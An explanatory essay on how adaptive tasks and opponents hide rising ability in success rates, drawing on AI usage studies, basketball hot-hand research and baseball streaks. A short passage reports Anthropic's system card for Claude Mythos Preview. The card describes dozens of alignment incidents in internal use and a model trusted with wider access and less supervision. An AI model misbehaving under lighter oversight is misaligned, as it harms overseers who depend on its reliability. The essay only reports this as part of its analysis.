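# Underestimated capability when tasks and adversaries adapt to a system's observed success

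## How a success rate can stay flat while ability rises

A success rate is the share of attempts that succeed: the shots that go in, the bugs that a program fixes, the exam questions that a model answers correctly. People judge athletes, fund managers, police forces and AI systems by such rates, since anyone can compute one and set it beside last year's. That comparison assumes that the attempts were about equally hard in both years. They may not have been, and one common reason is that the system did well the first time. Opponents defend harder against a player who keeps scoring. Users hand longer jobs to a coding assistant that coped with the short ones. Test writers drop the questions that every model can answer. The success rate can then stand still, or fall, while the system gets better. ("System" here covers a player or a police force as much as a computer program.)

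The *success rate* is the share of attempts that succeed, with no adjustment for how hard they were. *Capability*, or ability, is how likely a system is to succeed at tasks of a stated difficulty. *Difficulty* is how hard a task is, including any opposition, regardless of which system attempts it. A shot over a tall defender is therefore harder than the same shot in an empty gym. An *adaptive response* is a change in the tasks or the opposition caused by a system's earlier results.

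Tasks can also get harder for reasons unrelated to the system's success. A bad winter, for example, lowers a delivery firm's success rate, but bad and mild winters roughly cancel out over the years. When tasks get harder in response to the system's success, more years of data do not remove the distortion, because the response grows with the improvement that the rate is supposed to measure.

A recent study of software developers seems to show such a response. Melas-Kyriazi, in *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, describes the study, which followed developers at 500 companies that use the AI coding tool Cursor from July 2025 to March 2026. Two much stronger models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, came out in that time. Low-complexity requests rose 22% over the period, and high-complexity requests rose 68%. Developers first did more of the same kind of work and moved on to harder things only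 after four to six weeks.

### A changing mix of tasks

Suppose a system faces two kinds of task, easy and hard, and improves at both from one year to the next. Because it did well in the first year, people bring it many more hard tasks in the second.

| | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Mix, easy/hard | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | 90% | 30% | 80/20 | 78% |
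| Year two | 95% | 50% | 40/60 | 68% |

The overall rate is the average of the two columns, weighted by each year's mix of tasks. In year one that is 0.8 × 90% plus 0.2 × 30%, or 78%. In year two it is 0.4 × 95% plus 0.6 × 50%, or 68%. The rate fell ten points even though the system improved in both columns. On year one's mix, the year-two system would have scored 86%.

On the old mix of tasks, the system improved by eight points, from 78% to 86%. On the new mix, it improved by fourteen points, from the 54% that the year-one system would have scored to 68%. The two figures are equally correct because they measure improvement on different sets of tasks. Both are positive because the system got better at both easy and hard tasks. If it had improved on hard tasks but got worse on easy ones, the mix could have determined whether the overall rate rose or fell. Even with the actual improvements,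 the success rate would have stayed at 78% if 62% of the year-two tasks had been easy, and anyone watching only that total would have concluded that the system had not improved.

Statisticians call the extreme version of this Simpson's paradox, in which a difference that holds within every group reverses when the groups are pooled. *Simpson's Paradox in Clinical Research* (Bonovas and Piovani, 2023) gives a well-known example in which surgeons removed kidney stones either by open surgery or through a small puncture. Open surgery succeeded more often on small stones (93.1% against 86.7%) and on large or multiple stones (73.0% against 68.8%), yet its overall success rate was lower (78.0% against 82.6%). This happened because surgeons used it for most of the hard cases. Of the 343 patients with large or multiple stones, 263 had open surgery, while 270 of the 357 with small stones had the puncture.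 If each treatment had been used on all 700 patients, with the same success rates by stone size, open surgery would have succeeded in about 83% of cases and the puncture in about 78%.

Those figures don't show that surgeons sent the large stones to open surgery because of its record, so the example has a changing mix of cases but no proven adaptive response. The mix affects the overall success rate in the same way whether or not surgeons were responding to that record.

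The correction depends on a sensible grouping, and the grouping in another of Bonovas and Piovani's examples is less convincing. In eight Dutch hospitals, patients who received preventive antibiotics had fewer urinary infections overall (3.3% against 4.6%), but more in both the low-infection and the high-infection hospitals. Stone size is set before treatment, but a hospital's infection rate is partly a result of treatment, because antibiotics that worked well enough could move a hospital from the high group to the low one. Similarly, when tasks are grouped by difficulty, the measure of difficulty has to come from something other than the results under study. Otherwise it will include some of the effect it is meant to separate out.

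### Log-odds and the response ratio

Two bins are enough to show the problem, but real tasks vary by degrees. A standard way to handle this is the logistic model, which places ability and difficulty on a single scale and makes the chance of success depend on the gap between them:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Here P is the chance of success and exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. P is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher, 88% when it is two units higher, and 95% when it is three units higher. P depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Test designers estimate ability and difficulty from patterns of right and wrong answers.

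The unit of this scale is the *log-odds*, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. A 50% chance of success means odds of one to one, so the log-odds are zero. Rearranging the formula shows that the log-odds of success equal ability minus difficulty.

Log-odds are less intuitive than percentages, but they are more useful for comparing gains near 0% or 100%, where the same rise in ability changes a percentage less. In the two-bin example, the system gained five percentage points on easy tasks and twenty on hard ones. In log-odds, those gains are 0.75 and 0.85, close enough that a single rise in ability of about 0.8 accounts for both.

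In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) apply the same model to AI at work. They took more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government list of occupational duties, had 41 language models attempt them, and asked experienced workers whether a manager would accept the result without edits. They use the time a person would need as a proxy for difficulty. When a task is ten times longer, the log-odds of success are 0.27 lower, a drop of about 6.6 percentage points from a 60% success rate.

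With ability and difficulty in the same units, the strength of an adaptive response becomes a single number. The *response ratio*, r, is how far difficulty rises for each unit that ability rises. If ability goes up by some amount, difficulty goes up by r times that amount, and the difference is what reaches the success rate:

change in log-odds = (1 − r) × change in ability

Take a system that starts at a 50% success rate and gains 1.5 units of ability.

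| Response ratio | Rise in difficulty | Change in log-odds of success | New success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +1.5 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | +0.75 | 68% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 4/3 | 2.0 | −0.5 | 38% |

The system improves by the same amount in all four rows. With no response, the success rate rises to 82%. With a response half as large as the gain, it rises a little over half as much. When the response equals the gain (a ratio of 1), the rate stays flat, and when the response is larger, the rate falls even though the system has improved.

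The two-bin example belongs near the bottom of the table, with a response ratio of 1.5. Its hard tasks are about 3 units harder than its easy ones, and their share rose by 40 percentage points, so average difficulty rose by about 1.2 while ability rose by 0.8. The formula therefore predicts a fall of 0.4 in log-odds, while the actual fall, from 78% to 68%, is 0.51. They differ because the formula is exact only when all tasks in a given year are equally hard. For a mixture, it usually gets the sign right and the size roughly right.

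Someone who knows r can use the equation to calculate the change in ability from the change in the success rate, but the estimate is very sensitive to r when r is close to 1. If the log-odds rose by 0.15, ability rose by 0.75 if r is 0.8 and by 1.5 if r is 0.9. If r is exactly 1, the success rate provides no information about ability. The success rate alone isn't enough to estimate r, because it reflects only the difference between the change in ability and the change in difficulty, and both are unknown. A falling rate is equally consistent with an improving system whose tasks are quickly getting harder and a deteriorating system whose tasks haven't changed, so a claim of hidden improvement needs some evidence beyond the rate.

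The results of Mertens and colleagues can be used to estimate how much tasks would have to change to keep a success rate flat. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, frontier models' success on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60% to 70%, a gain of 0.44 in log-odds. The log-odds of success fell by 0.27 for each tenfold increase in task length, so the tasks would have had to become about forty times longer for success to stay at 60%. Users are unlikely to have lengthened their requests that much in fifteen months. But length is a weak measure of difficulty. It had no detectable relation to success in roughly half of the job families in the study, and users can make a request much harder without making it longer.

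The ratio can also vary for the same system, depending on who is responding, how much room they have and how long they have had. In the Cursor study, it was presumably close to zero for the first month after a better model arrived, and higher afterwards. The study's headline figures cover requests, not outcomes, so they can't be used to calculate r. They do suggest that measuring success in the first weeks after a release would have given a different result from measuring it in spring.

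### Which way the error runs

It would be convenient if raw success rates always understated progress, since everyone could then mark them up. They do not.

Opponents and test writers predictably make tasks harder as a system improves, which masks its gains. For example, a defense tightens against a strong attacker, or a benchmark's makers keep only the questions that current models get wrong. Users are harder to predict because they can respond in either of two ways.

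Users who are more skilled with AI may bring it harder tasks, which can lower their success rate. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, analyzed about 21,000 conversations between ChatGPT and members of the public, using a language model to grade each one for the user's skill with AI and the complexity of the task. Among the most skilled users, 64% of conversations contained at least one sign of failure, against 24% among the least skilled. The most skilled users' tasks also averaged 3.1 on a five-point complexity scale, compared with 1.5 for the least skilled. Once the researchers controlled for complexity and conversation length, greater skill was associated with more success. The study compares different people rather than following one system over time, and part of the gap in failure rates may arise because skilled users' failures are easier to detect. Skilled users object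 when an answer is wrong, whereas 86% of the failures in the least skilled group drew no visible complaint, and a grader could easily miss some failures of that kind. The reversal after adjustment is still what one would expect if harder tasks lowered the skilled users' success rate.

Users' demands can rise with a system's ability and still not rise enough to keep its success rate flat. In an earlier paper, *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), Potts and Sudhof found that failures fell from 41.7% of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to under 10% with newer models. One category, outright malfunctions, got worse, and they suggest that users may have come to expect more than the models can do. If they are right, demands still grew far less than ability did.

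Other users bring only tasks they expect to succeed, which inflates the success rate. Anthropic's fourth Economic Index report, which draws on conversations from November 2025, compares its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in ordinary use with the same model on fixed tasks from METR, a research organization that measures how long a task AI can complete. On METR's tasks, the success rate falls to 50% for tasks about two hours long. It falls to 50% at about 3.5 hours among business users of the model's programming interface, and at about 19 hours among users of the Claude.ai website. Anthropic attributes part of the gap to a *selection effect*, meaning that the observed tasks are not a neutral sample because people bring Claude those they are fairly confident it can do. Users also split long jobs into steps and correct the model along the way, and Claude itself judged whether the conversations succeeded,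 so the nearly tenfold gap between the website and METR's tasks does not measure selection alone.

Suppose users hand over a task only when they think the system has at least an 80% chance of completing it, and they judge this well. As the system improves, they hand over harder tasks but keep the same threshold, so the success rate stays a little over 80% year after year. That rate overestimates how well the system would do on all the tasks people want done, and it also doesn't reflect any of the system's improvement.

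### Capability, risk and the raw rate

A raw success rate can be misleading about capability but quite accurate about present risk. Suppose attackers improve and defenders keep pace, so that one attempt in a hundred gets through in both years. For a target with up-to-date defenses, the danger per attempt has not changed. But the attackers' ability has risen, and if the gain was 1.5 units, a target that did not upgrade now has about a 4% chance of being breached on any one attempt, up from 1%.

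Risk can also rise while the success rate improves. It depends on the failure rate, the number of attempts, and the damage each failure does. If a system fails half as often per task, takes on three times as many dangerous tasks, and does twice the damage when it fails, the expected harm triples.

Anthropic described a case of this in April 2026, in the system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview. By nearly every measure the company had, this was its best-aligned model yet, meaning the one that behaved most as its developers intended. The company still judged that the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released. It compared the model to a seasoned mountain guide, who may be more careful than a novice but still put clients in more danger, because clients hire the seasoned guide for harder climbs in more remote places.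 Likewise, Anthropic's staff had come to give the more reliable model wider access and less supervision, and its skill meant that a rare lapse could do more harm. The company ranked the risk by judgment rather than by formula, drawing on a few dozen incidents during internal use, nearly all of them with earlier versions of the model. But the reasoning does not depend on the ranking. People adapted to the model's good behavior by trusting it with more, and the added exposure could outweigh the lower rate of misbehavior.

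### Three ways to recover ability

To estimate capability, researchers can measure how hard each task was and compare the system's results with the usual results at that difficulty. This is called *difficulty adjustment*, and basketball analysts do it using the distance of a shot and the nearness of the defender. Researchers can also hold the tasks fixed by giving every version of a system the same test, whatever earlier versions scored on it. Or they can look for an outside cause, such as a rule change or a scheduling accident, that changed the tasks or the opposition for reasons unrelated to the system's record. Statisticians call such a cause an *instrument* if it affects the outcome only through the one variable it changes.

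## Basketball shooting and the difficulty of each shot

Basketball players, coaches and fans widely believe in the "hot hand", the idea that a player who has just made several shots is more likely to make the next one. In 1985 the psychologists Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky tested this belief using the shots of nine Philadelphia 76ers over 48 home games, free throws by the Boston Celtics, and a shooting experiment with 26 players from Cornell University's teams. A run of makes did not reliably raise the chance of another in any of the three. For about thirty years, most psychologists and economists treated the hot hand as a classic example of an illusion.

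The conclusion about games depends on an assumption about shot difficulty that Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky stated explicitly. They acknowledged that a layup is easier than a long jump shot, so a player's shots don't all have the same chance of going in. But they assumed that each player has a range of easy and hard shots, and that "each shot is randomly selected from this ensemble". If so, the difficulty of the next shot is unrelated to recent success, and any hot hand should show up in the sequence of makes and misses alone.

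However, a player who feels hot may choose harder shots rather than random ones, and defenders who have watched him score may guard him more closely. Such adaptations to a rise in ability that lasts minutes rather than years could hide a hot hand.

### A model of expected success

To test the assumption, *Heat Check* (Bocskocsky, Ezekowitz and Stein, 2014) used more than 83,000 shots from the 2012–13 NBA season. Six cameras in each of fifteen arenas, half the league, recorded the positions of the ball and all ten players 25 times a second. The researchers therefore knew where the shooter stood for each shot and how close the nearest defender was.

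They used these records to estimate expected success, the chance that a particular player makes a particular shot under the conditions when he takes it. The estimate comes from a linear regression with four groups of inputs. The first describes the shot: which two-by-two-foot square of the court it came from, which of thirteen types it was (dunk, hook shot, floater and so on), and whether it ended a fast break, when the defense is often still out of position. Players made 63% of fast-break shots and 43% of the rest. The second describes the defense: the nearest defender's distance, angle and height relative to the shooter, and whether a second defender was within four feet. The third is the game situation, measured by the score and the quarter. The fourth is a constant for each player, because a good jump shooter and a center who rarely leaves the basket have different chances from the same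 spot.

To check the model, the researchers fitted it to the first half of the season and predicted the second half. Predicted and actual percentages matched well, except that the hardest shots went in more often than predicted. This supports the model but doesn't guarantee that it is accurate for every kind of player. Shots it rates at 40% can go in 40% of the time overall even if it overestimates some shooters and underestimates others.

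Bocskocsky and colleagues then defined two measures of recent form, both over a player's last four shots in the same game. *Simple heat* is the share of those shots he made. *Complex heat* is that share minus the share the model predicted he would make. They illustrate the difference with two players who each took five shots. Thad Young made all five, for a simple heat of 100%, but they were layups and dunks and the model predicted 87%, so his complex heat was 13 points. Klay Thompson made three, for a simple heat of 60%, but from positions where the model predicted 35%, so his complex heat was higher than Young's, at 25 points.

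### What players and defenders do after a make

Basketball players tended to take harder shots when they had made more of their recent ones. For each additional shot made out of his last four, a player took his next shot about 0.57 feet further from the basket, compared with an average distance of 12.7 feet. The nearest defender stood about 0.053 feet closer, a little over half an inch. The player's chance of taking his team's next shot also rose by 1.4 percentage points, from a base of roughly 20%.

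These changes are small, and the change in the defender's distance is only about 1% of the usual four-foot gap. We also can't tell from them whether the shooter or the defense is responding. A hot player may take longer shots because he is confident or because the defense keeps him away from the basket. The gap may shrink because the defender moves closer or because the shooter takes a guarded shot he would normally pass up. This distinction doesn't matter for an adaptive response, since the shot gets harder either way.

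The expected-success model combines all this into one estimate of how likely a shot is to go in. When a player had made one more of his last four shots than expected, the estimate for his next shot was about one percentage point lower.

### Two adjustments, and a false cold hand

Bocskocsky and colleagues then tested whether a player's recent form predicts whether he makes his next shot. They used each measure of heat, with and without adjusting for the next shot's difficulty. The table converts their coefficients into the percentage-point change in the chance of making the next shot for one more make in the last four shots.

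| Measure of recent form | Next shot adjusted for difficulty? | Change in chance of a make |
|---|---|---|
| Simple heat | No | −0.28 (not significant) |
| Complex heat | No | −0.48 (weak evidence) |
| Simple heat | Yes | −0.60 (significant) |
| Complex heat | Yes | +0.53 (significant) |

The top row roughly repeats the 1985 analysis and gets the 1985 answer, no hot hand. The bottom row adjusts both the past shots and the present one, and a small hot hand appears. Since NBA players make about 45% of their shots, 0.53 points is a relative improvement of about 1.2%. (In the abstract of an earlier conference version, Bocskocsky and colleagues had put the effect at 1.2 to 2.4 percentage *points*, which is several times larger.)

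These figures also give a rough response ratio. One extra make is associated with a gain of 0.53 percentage points on shots of a given difficulty, and with a next shot that is about one point harder. At success rates near 45%, a point corresponds to about the same change in log-odds for both, so the ratio is around 2. The net effect should be a fall of about half a point, which is close to the second row of the table. But the standard error on the 0.53 is 0.24, so the ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to more than 10.

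A ratio above 1 means that people overreact, which can happen because teammates and opponents see a player's makes and misses, not his ability at a given moment. Over four shots, most of the variation is luck. A player who has merely been lucky will still attract defenders and be more willing to shoot from further out, but he has no extra ability to offset the harder shots.

The significant *negative* result in the third row comes from adjusting for only half of the problem. Suppose a player guarded by a very short defender has made three of his last four shots. His simple heat is 75%, which is high but about what anyone would expect in that matchup. His next shot will probably be easy too, because the short defender is still there. Players with high simple heat therefore include those in easy situations as well as those in good form.

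Adjusting for the next shot's difficulty would remove that advantage if the model measured difficulty perfectly, but its errors are related to the difficulty of the earlier shots. When Bocskocsky and colleagues split complex heat into its two parts, players whose last four shots had been easy made fewer of their next shots than the model predicted, by about 2.2 points for every ten points of past expected success. One likely reason, which the researchers acknowledge as a weakness, is that the model adds the same constant to all of a player's shots and ignores his specialties. It therefore overestimates the chance that a center who has been dunking will make a jump shot. Players like him often have high simple heat, so their shortfall looks like a penalty for recent success. Complex heat counts only the makes beyond what those easy shots should have produced.

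The same split also weakens the main result. With past expected success held constant, one more made shot raised the chance of making the next by only about 0.3 percentage points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. (The paper's text describes this table as a regression on shot difficulty, but the printed table is for made shots, and its numbers fit the paper's other results for made shots.) Complex heat rises when a player's past shots were hard, as well as when he made them, so part of the 0.53 points may come from errors in the difficulty model rather than from form.

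The researchers list other limits, several of which would hide a hot hand rather than create one:

- The cameras track the center of each player's body and not his arms. A defender with a hand in the shooter's face counts the same as one standing at the same distance with his arms down. If hot players see more raised hands, the model overrates their chances.
- Four shots are a noisy measure of form. Some of the players with high heat were just lucky, and mixing them with the truly hot ones pulls the estimate towards zero.
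- The expected-success model is itself fitted to shots that include hot ones. If players take hard shots mainly when hot, and make them, the model learns that hard shots are easier than they would be for a player in ordinary form. It then expects too much of hot players.

The last of these problems arises whenever a measure of difficulty comes from the results under study. The researchers also caution that a better specification might make such small effects insignificant. The tests cover only 43,475 of the shots because a player has no heat score until he has taken four shots in a game.

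### Two million shots without a hot hand

*Hot Shots* (Lantis and Nesson, 2019), a larger study of games, reached a different conclusion. It analyzed about 2.07 million field goal attempts (shots in open play) from twelve NBA seasons. Lantis and Nesson had no camera data for most of those years, but they knew the location and type of every shot and the state of the game.

They found a clear adaptive response to made shots. After making a shot, a player took his next one about 1.5 feet further out and almost 20 seconds sooner, and he was five percentage points more likely to take his team's next shot. The opposing team was five percentage points more likely to call a timeout in the next two minutes and two percentage points more likely to make a substitution. The timeouts and substitutions, at least, are clearly decisions by the defense. The responses grew with the streak. After four makes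 in a row, the player took his next shot more than three feet further out.

Lantis and Nesson also found, as Bocskocsky and colleagues had, that the result depends on whether the analysis adjusts for earlier shots. When they controlled only for the player's ability and the present shot, a make seemed to lower the chance of another. Adding the characteristics of the previous shot, above all its type, shrank that effect to almost nothing but did not turn it positive. After three makes in a row, the chance of making the next shot was 0.6 percentage points lower.

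The two studies differ little on the effect of a single make. Lantis and Nesson estimated how much factors missing from their data could have distorted their result, and put the true effect between −0.05 and +0.3 points. Bocskocsky and colleagues' estimate of 0.53 is outside that range, but its standard error is 0.24, so the two results hardly conflict. The studies do conflict on streaks. If each extra make adds 0.53 points, three should add about 1.6, but Lantis and Nesson found a fall.

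They attribute the difference to the two-stage method used by Bocskocsky and colleagues. They argue that estimating difficulty in one regression and feeding the prediction into another probably biases the result, and that it is better to put the shot's characteristics directly into a single regression, as they did. I don't think this settles the matter, because their main dataset has no defender positions.

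Data on the nearest defender's distance were available for two of the twelve seasons, and including them made the estimates, if anything, more negative. The data still did not record where the defender's hands were.

Lantis and Nesson also found that when a teammate took the next shot after a player scored, the teammate's defender stood further away, and the teammate was about 0.6 percentage points more likely to make a shot from a given distance. Some of the benefit of a player's success therefore goes to teammates, whose shots do not count toward his success rate. The team's expected points from its next shot still fell by 0.017, mainly because the player who had just scored shot again, from further out. Lantis and Nesson attribute much of this to overconfidence.

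### Shots that nobody can make harder

A more direct way to look for a hot hand is to use shots whose difficulty doesn't change with a player's recent success. Players get free throws after certain fouls, and always take them from the same line with no defender. Lantis and Nesson studied about 516,000 free throws, taken by the same players in the same games as the field goals they studied.

A player who had made his previous free throw was about six percentage points more likely to make the next one, mostly because good free-throw shooters are overrepresented among players who have just made one. To separate this effect from form, Lantis and Nesson controlled for each player's free-throw percentage in other games. The gap then fell to 2.1 percentage points, or 2.4 for throws that immediately followed another in the same set. After three or four makes in a row, it was about 4.5 percentage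 points.

The NBA's annual three-point contest is closer to ordinary shooting. Each player has 60 seconds to take 25 unguarded shots, five from each of five racks around the three-point line. In *Is it a Fallacy to Believe in the Hot Hand*, Miller and Sanjurjo (2015) coded 29 years of the contest from television broadcasts and concentrated on the 33 players with at least 100 shots. After three or more makes in a row, these players' shooting percentage was about six percentage points higher than it was otherwise. The improvement was statistically significant for eight of the 33, when chance alone would produce one or two.

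Players shoot a few percentage points better after a streak when difficulty is fixed and no better in games, but the adaptive response may not account for all of that difference, because games differ from contests in more than the defense. In games, a player's consecutive field goal attempts are on average three and a half minutes and almost 16 feet apart. If the hot hand comes from repeating the same movement, it may have faded before the next shot, whatever the defenders do.

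*Exploring the 'Hot Hand' in Basketball*, a research summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, describes Lantis and Nesson's analysis of 9,160 undefended shots from three-point contests held from 1986 to 2019. Players were about five percentage points more likely to make a shot after making the previous one from the same spot, but this advantage disappeared when they moved to the next rack. These results are some evidence that shooting ability can rise briefly when the difficulty is fixed, but they don't show how large that rise is in games, where the defense could hide it.

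### A different bias, from counting streaks

The six-point figure from the three-point contest includes a correction for a statistical bias that is unrelated to opponents and occurs even in coin flips. Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, showed that this bias had distorted the original Cornell experiment and explained it with three flips of a fair coin.

Suppose you flip the coin three times and write down the result of every flip that comes straight after a head. Then you work out what share of the results you wrote down are heads. There are eight equally likely sequences:

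| Sequence | Results written down | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | none | – |
| TTH | none | – |
| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

Two of the sequences have no share to record. The average share across the other six is (0 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 1/2 + 1) / 6 = 5/12, or about 42%, whereas most people expect 50%.

The coin is still fair. Pooled together, four of the eight flips in the middle column are heads. The average is lower because it weights every sequence equally. HHH supplies two heads but counts no more than HTT, which supplies a single tail. Heads that follow heads tend to cluster in a few sequences, so the average gives them too little weight.

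The same bias appears when a researcher calculates each player's percentage after a streak and then averages over players. It shrinks with more shots and grows with longer streaks. For a player who takes 100 shots and makes half of them at random, the percentage after three makes should be about eight percentage points lower than the percentage after three misses. With only 40 shots, the expected gap is about 20 points.

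Most of the Cornell players took 100 shots each, from a distance at which they would make about half. They hit 49% after three or more makes and 45% after three or more misses. Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky compared the difference with zero and found it insignificant, but they should have compared it with roughly minus eight percentage points. When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected each player's figure, the average difference rose from 3 points to 13 and was statistically significant. For comparison, the best three-point shooter in the NBA in 2015–16 was 12 points above the median.

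This counting bias and the adaptive response both hide a hot hand and are easily confused, but they need different remedies. Collecting more shots per player shrinks the counting bias until it hardly matters, but does not correct for defenders who respond to success. Even a perfect model of shot difficulty would not have removed the bias from the Cornell experiment, because its players shot without defenders.

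Both problems can affect the same study. In *Hand down, Man down* (2014), 26 NBA players shot 43.9% in games after three or more makes, and 49.2% after three or more misses. Harder shots after makes or the counting bias could explain that gap, and the raw percentages can't separate the two. Lantis and Nesson show that a regression also biases the estimated hot hand downward if it gives each player his own constant and uses his recent results as a predictor. Bocskocsky and colleagues did this in their unadjusted tests, so the true raw effect may be a little higher than the estimates in the top two rows of their table.

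### Where the debate stands

Gilovich was not persuaded by the correction and told a reporter in 2015 that his samples had been large enough for the original conclusions to stand. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2015) replied in *Explaining to Gilovich about the hot hand* that the samples were far too small. If a player's true chance of scoring is 50% after a miss and 55% after a make, even 1,000 shots would measure that five-point difference with a standard error of about three points, too imprecise to detect it reliably. Gelman thinks the 1985 paper was wrong to find no hot hand but right that fans greatly overestimate the effect and that people see streaks in random sequences.

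Small samples are also a problem for those who believe in the hot hand. Ritzwoller and Romano (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*, reanalyzed the Cornell data with tests that avoid the counting bias and account for the one or two shooters out of 26 who will look streaky by chance. Only the results of "Shooter 109", who missed 15 out of 18 shots and then made 16 in a row, were still significant. Apart from this player, they found little evidence against randomness. But they calculated that the controlled experiments were too small to detect streakiness of a realistic size, so the other 25 players may have had hot hands that 100 shots could not reveal.

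That makes the 13-point average less impressive than it first looks. The half a million free throws and the three-point contest are better evidence for a hot hand at fixed difficulty. The effect is smaller in the free throws, and several players show it individually in the contest.

In games, the average hot hand is close to zero and its sign is disputed. *The hot hand in the wild* (Pelechrinis and Winston, 2022) found that some individual players get hot in games, while the average player does worse than expected after consecutive makes. An average near zero could therefore hide real differences between players. *From streaks to synergies* (Bozhidarova, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a recent study of NBA streaks, describes the hot hand as "partially rehabilitated", which seems about right if it means that support for the effect is still limited.

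The evidence for the adaptive response is stronger than the evidence for the hot hand itself. Both large studies of games found that players took longer shots and faced closer defenders after success, so the assumption that players draw their shots at random is false. But the estimated hidden rise in ability is small enough to depend on how well the researchers measured shot difficulty. Studying a sport in which opponents have less freedom to respond can reduce that dependence, and researchers usually choose baseball.

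## Baseball batting, where opponents have less room to respond

A basketball team can send a second defender at a player who keeps scoring, though this leaves one of his teammates less closely guarded. A baseball team can't take a defender from one batter to use against another, because batters come up one at a time in a fixed order, each facing a pitcher and eight fielders. If hot streaks are real and basketball defenses hide them, they should be easier to see in baseball. Green and Zwiebel (2018), in *The Hot-Hand Fallacy*, tested this on major-league games and found a hot hand in all ten statistics they examined.

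They make the strong claim that basketball defenses can shift their effort until every player's shots are about equally likely to go in, at which point shooting percentages are a poor guide to who is shooting well. Mayyasi (2014), in *Can An Athlete Be Streaky?*, cites their figures for the 2012–13 NBA season, which fit this pattern. The twenty leading scorers had a slightly lower median shooting percentage than the average starter. Few people would conclude that the leading scorers are ordinary shooters, because they take harder shots against better defenders.

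### A game between a shooter and a defender

A small game-theory example shows how this leveling works. A shooter can shoot from inside or outside, and a defender must decide which to guard before knowing where the shot will come from. The table gives the chance that the shot goes in.

| | Defender guards inside | Defender guards outside |
|---|---|---|
| Inside shot | 30% | 70% |
| Outside shot | 60% | 20% |

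A defender who always guarded inside would face only outside shots, and 60% of them would go in, so he has to guard outside some of the time. If he guards outside a fraction q of the time, inside shots succeed (30 + 40q)% of the time and outside shots (60 − 40q)%. If one shot succeeds more often, the shooter prefers it and the defender has a reason to guard against it more. Both succeed 45% of the time when q is 37.5%. The shooter splits his shots evenly, because with any other split the defender could gain by always guarding one spot. This is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own behavior.

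Now the shooter improves by ten percentage points from outside, whether guarded or not, so the bottom row becomes 70% and 30%. If the defender kept his old strategy, outside shots would succeed 55% of the time and inside shots 45%, making it clear which had improved. But he now guards outside half the time, so both kinds of shot succeed 50% of the time. The success rate for outside shots rises by only five points instead of ten, and the rate for inside shots also rises by five, even though the shooter is no better at them.

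In log-odds, the shooter's outside ability rose by 0.4 and the difficulty of his outside shots rose by 0.2, a response ratio of 0.5. The ratio is exactly a half because guarding takes 40 points off both inside and outside shots. If it took 60 points off outside shots and 20 off inside shots, three-quarters of the gain would disappear. However, a better shooter never ends up with a lower equilibrium success rate in a game like this one. The ratio of about 2 in the basketball camera data, if accurate, is therefore too high to be a correct response.

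Green and Zwiebel's argument is similar, but with two players, one hot and one not, in place of the two kinds of shot. The defense shifts toward the hot player until both have the same percentage. Comparing the players then shows no difference, even though the team's overall rate has risen from 45% to 50%. If the defense could not shift, the hot player's percentage would show the full ten-point gain, and Green and Zwiebel think baseball is close to that case.

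### Ten statistics over twelve seasons

They used play-by-play records for 2000 to 2011 from Retrosheet, a public archive of baseball games. Andrews (2014), in *Why the "Hot Hand" May Be Real After All*, puts the total at about 2 million at-bats. The ten statistics are five outcomes, each measured for batters and for pitchers: hits, home runs, strikeouts, walks, and times the batter reached base by any of the usual means. (A walk is a free trip to first base, which the batter gets when the pitcher throws four pitches outside the hitting zone that he doesn't swing at.)

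Recent form is a player's record over his last 25 attempts, or about a week for a regular batter. Green and Zwiebel asked whether it predicts the result of his next attempt after accounting for his ability, which they measured from the rest of the season, excluding a window of 50 at-bats around that attempt. They also controlled for the opposing player's ability, whether the batter was at home, the stadium and year, and whether the batter and pitcher used the same hand, which usually favors the pitcher. They defined "hot" in several ways, including a definition that counts a batter as hot when his recent record is in the top 5% of his own distribution.

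The effect of being hot was between half and one standard deviation of ability across players. Mayyasi quotes the working paper as saying this is equivalent to a 50th-percentile batter hitting like a 75th-percentile one after a strong recent spell. According to Andrews, a hot batter's on-base percentage was 25 to 30 thousandths higher than a cold batter's, and he was 30% more likely to hit a home run.

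These descriptions sound very different in size, mostly because major-league players are close together in ability, so a small change can move a player past many of his peers. In the *Online Appendix for The Hot Hand Fallacy* (2017), Green and Zwiebel try stricter and looser definitions of "hot" and find that a hot batter reaches base between 8 and 19 more times per thousand attempts than he otherwise would.

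The appendix also repeats the analysis with longer and shorter records of form. The table shows how many percentage points the chance of each outcome rises when its recent rate is ten points higher.

| | Hits | Home runs | Strikeouts | On base | Walks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batters, last 40 attempts | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Batters, last 10 attempts | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
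| Pitchers, last 40 attempts | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Pitchers, last 10 attempts | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

All twenty results are statistically significant. Every figure is larger for 40 attempts than for 10, as expected if a short run of results is mostly luck.

### Opponents still respond

Baseball teams have some ways to respond to a hot batter. They can bring in a fresh pitcher, or pitch so carefully that the batter gets little he can hit, accepting that he may walk. Green and Zwiebel found signs of this careful pitching. When a batter's recent home-run rate was ten points higher, pitchers were about 0.8 points more likely to walk him, even after allowing for how often he had been walking. Recent hits had only a tenth of that effect. Pitchers therefore seem especially wary of recent power, though a batter who is seeing the ball well may also be better at leaving bad pitches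 alone.

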